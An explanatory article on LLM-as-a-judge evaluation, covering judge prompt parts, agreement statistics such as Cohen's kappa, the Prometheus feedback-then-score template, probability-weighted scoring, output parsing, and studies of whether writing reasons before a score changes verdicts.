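# Scoring prompts for LLM judges: written feedback before a score, pairwise choice, and the effect of prompt wording on verdicts

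## What an LLM judge is and what its prompt contains

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that somebody asks to evaluate a piece of text, usually text that another model wrote. It returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between two answers or a tie. Everything the judge receives makes up the judge prompt: the instruction, the criteria, the text to evaluate and the format the verdict must take. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as

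$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text to evaluate, $C$ is the rest of the prompt, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $P_{LLM}$ is the model, which turns the joined text into an evaluation $\mathcal{E}$. There is not much in the formula, but it does make one thing plain. The verdict depends on $C$ as well as on $x$, so two people who put the same answer into different prompts have not taken the same measurement.

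Developers use models as graders because simpler automatic methods fail on many tasks, and people, who can grade those tasks, are slow and expensive. A program can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing strings, but a travel blog post about Hawaii has no single correct text to compare against. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, and Gu and colleagues note that they do poorly on stories and instructional writing for that reason. String matching is unreliable even for trivia. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of grading nine models' answers to trivia questions. Exact matching agreed with the human grades 26 percentage points less often than human graders agreed with their own majority, because it marks a correct answer wrong if it contains a few extra words.

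The most familiar use of LLM judges is in benchmarks. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests models for the German public sector, uses a judge for metrics such as faithfulness and factual correctness. Judges are also used in safety evaluations. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it carried warnings. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a use in training called preference-based alignment, where judges' verdicts about which answer is better help to shape another model. Reward models are closely related to judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that they score each response separately, and the response with the higher score is the preferred one. A judge's mistakes can give a model the wrong place in a benchmark ranking or, if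 the judge is used in training, affect the trained model's behaviour.

### MT-Bench and the first agreement figures

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and its best-known numbers. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the pairs as well.

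In the best-known result, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched a human vote on the first turn 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, and treating pairs as ties if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as a second human did, which is impressive for 2023. But the 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes where both GPT-4 and the human had a preference.

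The human choices used as the standard were also less firm than they appear. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

The same paper named the biases that later work has measured. Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by taking 23 answers that contained a list and padding each list with reworded copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time. The researchers also suspected that judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to tell.

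Verbosity bias seems to have shrunk. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This evidence is limited because they used a single prompt and did not repeat the padding attack.

### The parts of a judge prompt

The default prompts in Zheng and colleagues contain most of the parts that judge prompts still have.

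| Part | Purpose | In the prompts of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sets the task | Act as an impartial judge |
| Criteria | Name the qualities that count | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail |
| Warnings (optional) | Name what should not count | Order, length and the assistants' names, in the pairwise prompt |
| Material | Supplies the question and one or two responses | Each response between a start line and an end line |
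| Reference answer (optional) | Shows what a good answer looks like | Added for maths and reasoning |
| Output format | Lets a program read the verdict | A short explanation, then a letter or a number from 1 to 10 in double square brackets |

A criterion becomes a rubric when the prompt also describes what earns each score. For example, "Accuracy, 1 to 5" is a criterion with a scale. It starts to become a rubric when the prompt adds that a 5 has no false statements and a 3 has one minor error. The template of Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, contains such a rubric.

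The optional parts of the prompt can change verdicts a great deal. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and pasted its solution into the prompt as a reference answer. Twenty trials on one old model give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

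Output format matters because a verdict that a program cannot read is a missing data point. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, GPT-5.5 returned a valid judgment for 99.5% of 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%, which leaves almost a thousand responses without a valid judgment from Claude.

In pointwise scoring the judge receives one response and returns a score on a fixed scale. A minimal prompt for it could be:

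```
Rate how well the response answers the question.
Use a whole number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

Question: {question}
Response: {response}

Reply with the number only.
```

In pairwise selection the judge receives two responses and picks one, or declares a tie where the prompt allows it:

```
Decide which response answers the question better.

Question: {question}
Response A: {response_a}
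Response B: {response_b}

Reply with A, B or Tie only.
```

Neither prompt has a rubric, a reference answer or any request for feedback, meaning a written assessment to go with the verdict.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is:

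$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to write its score, and at temperature 1 the token "3" has probability 0.2, "4" has 0.5 and "5" has 0.3. Over many runs, about half the scores will be 4. At temperature 0.5, the share of 4s rises to about 0.66. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token, so the score is 4 and doesn't show that 5 was more likely than 3. An average weighted by the temperature 1 probabilities, 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1, does reflect that difference. Calculating it requires the token probabilities, which most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not expose.

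If the prompt asks for feedback before the score, the probability of each possible score depends on the feedback the judge has just written, so one different word early in the feedback can change the score.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but not perfectly so. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same MT-Bench items at temperature zero, and agreement between the runs averaged 0.944 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also cite earlier studies in which a judge repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

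### Correlation, raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Correlation with human scores measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. The common version in this literature, Spearman's ρ, compares only the rankings. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant gap between the two sets of scores. If people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, ρ is 1 even though each of the judge's scores is one point below the human score.

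A judge can rank models accurately and still be unreliable on individual responses. Thakur and colleagues tested a crude rule that marks an answer correct if it contains the reference string. The rule ranked their nine models almost exactly as humans did (ρ = 0.99), but it was mediocre at judging individual answers.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. The trouble with it is that two raters who use the same label most of the time will agree often whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

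$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the share of items on which the two raters would match by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Take 100 responses that a human and a judge each label safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" for 90 of them. The human calls 5 others unsafe and the judge calls them safe; for the last 5 it is the other way round. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "safe" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The counts come from Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, who used them for two people labelling dialogue and, through a small slip, print −0.048. They set them beside a case with the same raw agreement and evenly spread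 labels:

| | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all labels the same | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Labels evenly spread | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

This happens in practice, especially in safety work, where violations are rare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took responses to requests for things like financial advice, translated them into five languages, and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two ratings per item, was 0.09. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaving coding agents, reports kappas near or below zero for the same reason.

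People disagree about whether a low kappa reflects a problem with the judge or with the statistic. Di Eugenio and Glass thought their two raters agreed substantially in both cases, and proposed reporting $2p_o - 1$, which is 0.8 for both, next to kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are deliberately skewed, and reports $2p_o - 1$ among other measures.

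For a safety evaluation, the low kappa seems to reflect the judge's performance better than the raw agreement does. The judge in the example missed every response that the human called unsafe, and a program that always printed "safe" would have had higher raw agreement, at 95%. But kappa can change sharply when one label is rare. Moving two responses from "both safe" to "both unsafe" raises it from −0.05 to 0.23 without changing the raw agreement, so it makes sense to publish the counts.

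When labels are spread more evenly, percent agreement and kappa can be close. The two judges in *SciIntBench* agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.942. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot users who show signs of psychosis, the three judges' kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

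The way ties are counted can change how closely a judge appears to agree with humans. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and they attributed the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because with the chance agreement of one third that they assume, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, but their kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.49 under the same assumption, about the same as the judges of 2026. Much of the shortfall on MT-Bench is probably disagreement about what counts as a tie.

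### Repeatability, robustness and accuracy

Anyone who says that a judge is "reliable" could mean several things, and it pays to ask which.

Repeatability is whether a judge gives the same verdict when it receives an identical prompt again, and a change in verdict is called repeat disagreement. In *MÖVE*, ten runs of the same judge on the same 200 items per task left an uncertainty about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

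Robustness is whether the verdict stays the same after changes that should not affect it. Two failures of robustness are order flips, where the judge picks a different response after the two swap places, and prompt sensitivity, where verdicts change when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. A judge that gives different verdicts on identical prompts will also do so on reworded ones, so only the change beyond this repeat disagreement counts as prompt sensitivity.

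Accuracy is whether the verdict is right, or, where nothing settles what is right, whether it matches careful human judgement.

A judge that always answers "A" is perfectly repeatable and has no robustness at all. One that always picks the longer response repeats itself and survives every swap, and is still wrong whenever the shorter response is better. Norman and colleagues measured all three properties on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs have labels for objective correctness:

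| Judge | Repeatability (1 is perfect) | Order flips | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model, is slightly more repeatable than Claude Opus 4.6 but is wrong far more often. MiniMax M2.7 is the least repeatable of the three but much more accurate than Qwen. Choosing a judge by repeatability alone would therefore mean choosing Qwen, the least accurate model in the table.

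Agreement among several judges doesn't show that they are accurate either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people grade legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another moderately (alpha 0.41), while the people hardly agreed at all (0.09). Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own. They may, but when people agree this little, their average is an unreliable standard, and even an excellent judge might not correlate strongly with it.

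A judge can also be steady because it barely reacts to anything. A judge that gives every response a 4 passes any test of repeatability or robustness, but it has no resolution, meaning it can't tell apart responses that differ in quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges with edits to a text's surface and edits to its claims. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under surface edits and 0.319 for responding to edits to the claims. They tended to detect when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed when it made a claim more certain.

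## The feedback-then-score template, part by part

A judge that receives only a scale from 1 to 5 has to decide what a 3 means. One remedy is to describe every score in the prompt and make the judge write feedback before it gives a number. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) published a template of this kind in *Prometheus*, along with a model trained to answer it. Several software libraries have since copied the template. They wanted a judge that anyone could run and that no company could change without warning. GPT-4 met neither condition, and they estimated that using it to grade a batch of models on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000.

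### The parts in order

The template opens with a task description that lists the material that follows and gives the judge four instructions. The judge must write detailed feedback "strictly based on" the rubric, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5, follow a set output format, and add nothing else.

The words "strictly based on" are there to limit the judge to one criterion. Without them, a judge might take marks off for a missing detail or add some for a friendly tone, even if the rubric is only about whether a child could follow the explanation. Kim and colleagues had narrow questions in mind, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss.

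The score is a whole number because the rubric describes five levels and nothing in between. A 3.5 would match no description.

The template puts the marker `[RESULT]` between the feedback and the score. Feedback often contains digits ("the response gives 3 reasons"), so a program uses the marker to find the score. Kim and colleagues also found that their trained model's output broke down without a phrase like this before the score.

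The template then presents the instruction that the graded model received, its response, and a reference answer labeled as one that would earn a 5. The judge can compare the response with the reference answer instead of having to work out what a good answer would be while grading.

The rubric comes last, and its criterion is usually a question. The five score descriptions are meant to stop the judge from giving a 1 to everything with a small flaw, or a 5 to everything that looks good at first glance. For that to work, they should improve in even steps, and Kim and colleagues checked that the tone of their descriptions rose steadily from score 1 to score 5. The prompt then ends with the label "Feedback:", so the judge writes its assessment next.

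### A worked example

Here is an invented prompt with the same parts in the same order:

```
TASK
Assess the response using only the rubric.
Write your feedback first, then a whole number from 1 to 5.
Format: (feedback) [RESULT] (number)
Write nothing else.
```

INSTRUCTION
A recipe for four people uses 300 g of rice.
How much do I need for six?

RESPONSE
Work out the amount for one person, then multiply.
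300 ÷ 4 = 70, so six people need 420 g.

REFERENCE ANSWER (SCORE 5)
One person needs 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g. Six people need 75 × 6 = 450 g.

RUBRIC
Is the amount right, and can the reader follow how to get it?
Score 1: The amount is wrong and there is no method.
Score 2: The amount is wrong because the method is wrong.
Score 3: The method is right, but a slip makes the amount wrong.
Score 4: The amount is right, but a step is missing.
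Score 5: The amount is right and every step is there.

FEEDBACK:
```

A good judge might write:

> The response uses the right method, which is to find the amount for one person and multiply by six. But 300 ÷ 4 is 75, not 70, so the answer should be 450 g. This fits the description of score 3, a right method with a slip. Score 4 requires the right amount. [RESULT] 3

A program finds the marker, reads the digit after it and stores a 3.

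Without the rubric, a grader could defend a 2 because the cook ends up short of rice, or a 4 because the explanation is clear. The rubric's third description determines the score. The feedback also makes the score easy to check, since a reader can see which description the judge chose and whether the judge's claim about the division is true.

### The training data

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write nearly all of their training data, which they call the Feedback Collection. They built it in four steps:

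1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked for a new one, then had it paraphrase the result so that the judge would cope with different wordings. This gave 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5. That makes 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one aimed at each score, and feedback to justify the score. That makes 100,000 responses with feedback.

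They then trained Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, to write the feedback and then the score when given the rest.

There are exactly 20,000 responses for each score. This guards against a bias towards particular scores, because a judge trained mostly on 5s can do well by guessing 5. Kim and colleagues also trained a comparison model on FLASK, an existing dataset whose scores were so heavily skewed towards 5 that balancing the scores cut it from 67,500 responses to 30,000.

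The responses are also about equally long at every score, mostly near 200 tokens, because the researchers told GPT-4 to match the number of sentences in the reference answer. If the better responses had been longer, the judge could have learned to reward length. The trained judge showed no sign of favouring longer responses on their test data, but that data included no responses padded to fool it.

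A judge normally reads a response and then scores it, but in Prometheus's training data the score came first and GPT-4 wrote a response to fit it. The label is therefore the intended score, which may not be the score the response deserves. When GPT-4 later graded test responses made in the same way, its grades had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the intended scores, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus. Prometheus may have learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2, which is not the same as recognising a poor response.

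### How well Prometheus scored

In the main comparison, people and LLM judges graded 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Scores from the larger Prometheus model, which has 13 billion parameters, had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line.

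That was a striking result in 2023 for a small open model, but 45 responses is a small sample. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus and GPT-4 were tied. The researchers also left out maths and coding questions.

On three other benchmarks, which used answers from real models, the correlation between Prometheus's scores and GPT-4's was about 0.47, far below the 0.86 on its own test. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human scores for 2,000 FLASK responses. The correlation was 0.449 for the original Prometheus and 0.679 for a newer GPT-4. The FLASK figure is probably the better guide to how the original Prometheus did on unfamiliar work.

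People preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time, and when they rejected GPT-4's, it was mainly for being too general. But specific feedback can be wrong. In one of the published examples, a man stands facing a pole just after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls to his right. GPT-4's feedback correctly gives his direction as south and Prometheus's gives it as west, yet the annotators marked GPT-4's down as too abstract. In another example, Prometheus gave a 5 to a program that counted every word in a file instead of the one word it was supposed to count, a bug that GPT-4 caught.

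Repeatability was also poor. Kim and colleagues ran the original judge at temperature 1 because it did not write meaningful feedback at temperature 0. In the 2024 paper, each judge graded the same responses three times with random sampling. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.52 to 0.57 for Prometheus, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus.

### Removing one part at a time

To see what each part contributes, Kim and colleagues retrained the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Prometheus with one part missing each time. The table shows how well each model's scores correlate with GPT-4, not with people. On the home test, the scores are compared with the score GPT-4 was aiming for, and on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, with the score GPT-4 gave.

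| Version | Home test, familiar rubrics | Home test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No feedback, only a score | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurts the most in every column. The home test probably exaggerates this effect, because GPT-4 was given the reference answer when it wrote the weaker responses, so any departure from the reference is an unusually good clue that a response is weak. On Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric hurts about as much as removing the reference answer, and removing the feedback hurts least. On the home test, removing the feedback hurts almost as much as removing the reference answer.

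All of this concerns what to train a judge on. A general-purpose model that has never seen the template might respond quite differently when a part is removed, and these results don't show whether feedback would improve its scores.

### Prometheus 2 and later rubric judges

The first Prometheus could only score one response at a time. Kim and colleagues added pairwise selection in 2024. They paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and had GPT-4 write feedback on what the two responses in each pair had in common and where they differed. This gave 200,000 comparisons. The pairwise prompt keeps the criterion but drops the five score descriptions because the judge no longer gives a score.

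Their more surprising finding concerned how to combine the two skills. Training one model on both kinds of data made it slightly worse at scoring than training on scores alone. What worked was to train two models separately and merge their weights, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average:

$$\theta_{final} = \alpha\,\theta_{score} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{pair}$$

The larger version's scores had an average correlation with GPT-4's of 0.595 after joint training, 0.625 after training on scores alone and 0.670 after merging. Merging two models trained on the same format did not produce this gain, so the benefit seems to come from mixing formats. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain why merging helps.

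Against human scores on FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 reached 0.555. That closed about half of the gap between its predecessor and GPT-4.

Removing the reference answer still lowered the correlation with human scores on FLASK, from 0.679 to 0.616 for GPT-4 and from 0.555 to 0.411 for the larger Prometheus 2. A judge always trained with a reference answer seems to come to depend on it. The model card, prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, lists the reference answer as a required part of the prompt. But according to PrometheusEval's *API Reference*, the default template in the project's software leaves it out, so anyone who uses the default loses the part that contributed most in the retraining experiment.

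Prometheus 2 is also less flexible than a general-purpose model. It can only give a whole number from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B. Kim and colleagues say it can't handle a 10-point scale or a checklist.

General-purpose models have since become good enough to use the template without special training. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, tested ways to catch wrong answers from systems that look up documents before replying. Sardana gave Prometheus 2 a custom five-level rubric but no reference answer, and gave GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, a prompt that described five scores and asked for a short explanation before the number. Prometheus 2 was one of the two best methods on medical abstracts and on simplified explanations. GPT-4o-mini did better on both sets of financial questions and on a set that required counting and arithmetic. The lack of a reference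 answer may have hurt Prometheus 2's results, but many real systems have no reference answer to provide.

Some later judges dropped the five-point scale. Lynx, another trained judge in the same comparison, writes its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL. An example in NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* scores with words such as "partial" and "complete", which the judge returns in JSON instead of using the `[RESULT]` marker.

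### The parsed integer and the weighted mean

A program can parse the judge's output, meaning that it reads the digit the judge wrote, or it can use the probability-weighted mean instead. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, made the weighted mean popular:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is one of the allowed scores and $p(s_i)$ is the judge's probability for it. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores 3, 4 and 5 gave a mean of 4.1, while the most likely score was 4. Suppose a second response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the same scores. The two responses tie if we use the most likely score, which is 4 for both, but the second response's mean of 4.3 breaks the tie.

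Liu and colleagues wanted to solve the problem of ties like these. They also wanted to address a second problem, which was that a judge tended to give most texts the same digit, often 3, so good and bad texts received similar scores.

In G-Eval, the model first writes a list of evaluation steps from the criterion, before it has seen any text to grade. Those steps then go into every prompt, above a form that allows only scores. G-Eval is therefore not a feedback-then-score method, although descriptions of it often mention its "chain of thought". In one of the published prompts, the last step is to explain the rating, but the form right below it has no space for an explanation.

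The probabilities of the allowed digits have to add up to 1, but a judge may put some probability on other tokens, such as the word "four". Suppose it gives 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27 to the digits 3, 4 and 5 and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. The raw sum is 3.69, which is too low. Dividing by 0.90, the total for the allowed digits, restores the 4.1.

GPT-4 did not output its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores per item at temperature 1 and averaged them. The average is only an estimate. For the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the standard deviation of a single score is 0.7, and the standard error of an average of 20 is about 0.16, nearly as large as the gap between 4.1 and 4.3.

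The weighted mean tends to agree better with people. On news summaries, it raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of responses with known human preferences, and the mean beat the likeliest verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored the responses one at a time on a nine-point scale without feedback, its likeliest scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. The mean was right on 72% of those tied pairs, so the probabilities contained information that was missing from the integer scores.

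*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the mean beat the most likely score in most runs with a set of small open judges. In alignment research, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate how well responses fit human values from 0 to 100, and records the probability-weighted mean. If the judge gives 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the result is 34.

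The mean works much less well with the Prometheus template, because writing feedback first leaves little uncertainty about the score. Once the judge has written that a response uses the right method but contains a slip, the digit 3 is almost certain. Wang and colleagues measured this effect with prompts that asked for a brief explanation before the score, and the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities fell by more than half. When the smaller Prometheus 2 scored one response at a time without an explanation, the mean was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the most likely score. With an explanation, it was only 0.3 points more accurate. The original training data can only have made this worse, since GPT-4 was instructed to state the overall score in the last sentence of its feedback. A judge trained on that data has usually given its verdict before it reaches the marker.

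Sampling the whole output several times, feedback included, and averaging the scores gives both feedback and a useful mean. The mean then accounts for cases where the feedback would have focused on something else and led to a different score, but twenty samples require generating twenty times as much text.

A mean can also be a score whose rubric description the judge didn't choose. If a judge's scores are split evenly between 1 and 5, the mean is 3, even though the judge may never have matched the response to the description of a 3.

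### When the program cannot read the score

Sometimes the judge does not keep to the format, so the program finds no score. This happened constantly with the untrained Llama-2-Chat models. Kim and colleagues added rules to accept small deviations such as "Score: 4 out of 5", but still could not read many of the outputs. Training on the template largely fixed the problem, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept to the format when the prompt was good.

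Parsers differ in what they accept. The one in distilabel, a library from Argilla, looks for a full stop, a space, the marker and then digits. Cutting the text at the marker would be unsafe, according to a comment in its code, because the feedback may also contain the marker. But the pattern cannot match across a line break, so it fails on feedback with two paragraphs. It also reads "4.5" as 4 and would accept a score of 45. The pairwise parser in LlamaIndex's *prometheus2 cookbook* cuts the text at the marker and returns nothing unless there are exactly two pieces and the second is exactly "A" or "B", so it would reject "A" followed by a full stop.

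The strict parser loses more verdicts than a lenient one, but the missing verdicts are visible. A lenient parser that takes the last digit in the output would record "Score: 4 out of 5" as a 5, with no sign of an error.

The simplest remedy for a failed parse is to run the judge again. Kim and colleagues reran the judge until it produced a score, to make the comparison fair, but described this as impractical for regular use. PrometheusEval allows up to ten retries by default. Retrying is harmless if failures are random, but if the judge tends to break the format on strange or very poor responses, the scores come only from the attempts that followed the format, and those may not be typical.

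Another remedy is to have a second model extract the answer from the output. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes this for a medical benchmark, where a strict parser had counted correct measurements as misses because of their format. The project now produces both a strict report and a format-tolerant one, and the gap between them shows how much of a model's apparent failure was due to formatting. The same check would work on a judge's scores.

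Any scores still missing after that can change the result. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses, and 95 of the scores are readable and average 4.0. Leaving out the other five keeps the average at 4.0, while counting each of them as a 1 lowers it to 3.85. That gap could easily change which of two similar models ranks higher, so a published average should come with the number of unreadable scores and the rule for handling them.

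## Does writing feedback first change or improve the verdict?

The feedback-then-score template puts the feedback first for a reason that is easy to accept. The argument runs like this:

1. A language model writes from left to right. A score written last can depend on the feedback, while feedback written last can't change the score and can only defend it.
2. The feedback tracks the quality of the response.
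3. So a score written after the feedback is better than one written before it.

A judge that scores first can't use feedback it hasn't written yet, but it has already processed the whole judge prompt, including the response, and may have worked out most of what it needs. Writing feedback first gives it more computation and room to record intermediate results, such as 300 ÷ 4 = 75. This improves the score only if the judge couldn't have done as well without it.

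The argument depends mostly on the claim that feedback tracks quality. If that claim is false, writing feedback first will make the score worse, because the score will depend on mistaken feedback.

### The order of reasons and score

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, directly tested whether the order of score and reasons affects the score. They sorted dialogues written by a language model into 25 sets, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Four GPT models rated the sets from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The prompt asked for the score alone, the score and then reasons, or reasons and then the score. Each model rated every set ten times with each version of the prompt.

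These are the mean scores for three of the judges when the prompt described the output format:

| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

For the June version of GPT-4, putting the reasons before the score raised the mean score from 3.26 to 5.34. That is a large change for swapping two fields in the output format, so scores from the two prompts can't be compared.

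The scores shifted, but Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we can't tell whether 3.26 or 5.34 is closer to the truth. The known problem in every set doesn't show that the harsher judge was better. A judge that added two points to every score would produce the same averages, and it would be no better at telling a terrible set of dialogues from a slightly flawed one.

The November version of GPT-4 doesn't follow the pattern. It scored harshly in every condition, and slightly less harshly when it gave its reasons first.

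Asking for feedback after the score can change the score, as the first two columns show. The request made almost no difference for the June GPT-4, but the other two judges gave scores 0.63 and 0.95 points higher with it, even though they hadn't yet written any feedback. The likely reason is that the request is part of the judge prompt. It told the judge to "point out the issues", which may have made it look harder for them. An experiment that compares a prompt with feedback to one without it therefore measures the combined effect of writing the feedback and being asked for it.

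Writing the reasons first may have had one real benefit, which was to help the judges apply the prompt's five special rules, such as giving the number of issues more weight than their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, most scores fell and the differences between the output formats shrank. But this test used a single set of dialogues.

### Consistency without an explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in which 13 judges chose between two answers. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and showed each pair in both orders. A pair counts as a mismatch if the two verdicts disagree, for example if the judge picks a different answer after the swap or declares a tie in only one order.

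The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability. The hard pairs came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the answers were much closer in quality. The standard prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, while the other asked for the verdict alone.

Here is the share of mismatched pairs for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
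|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent.

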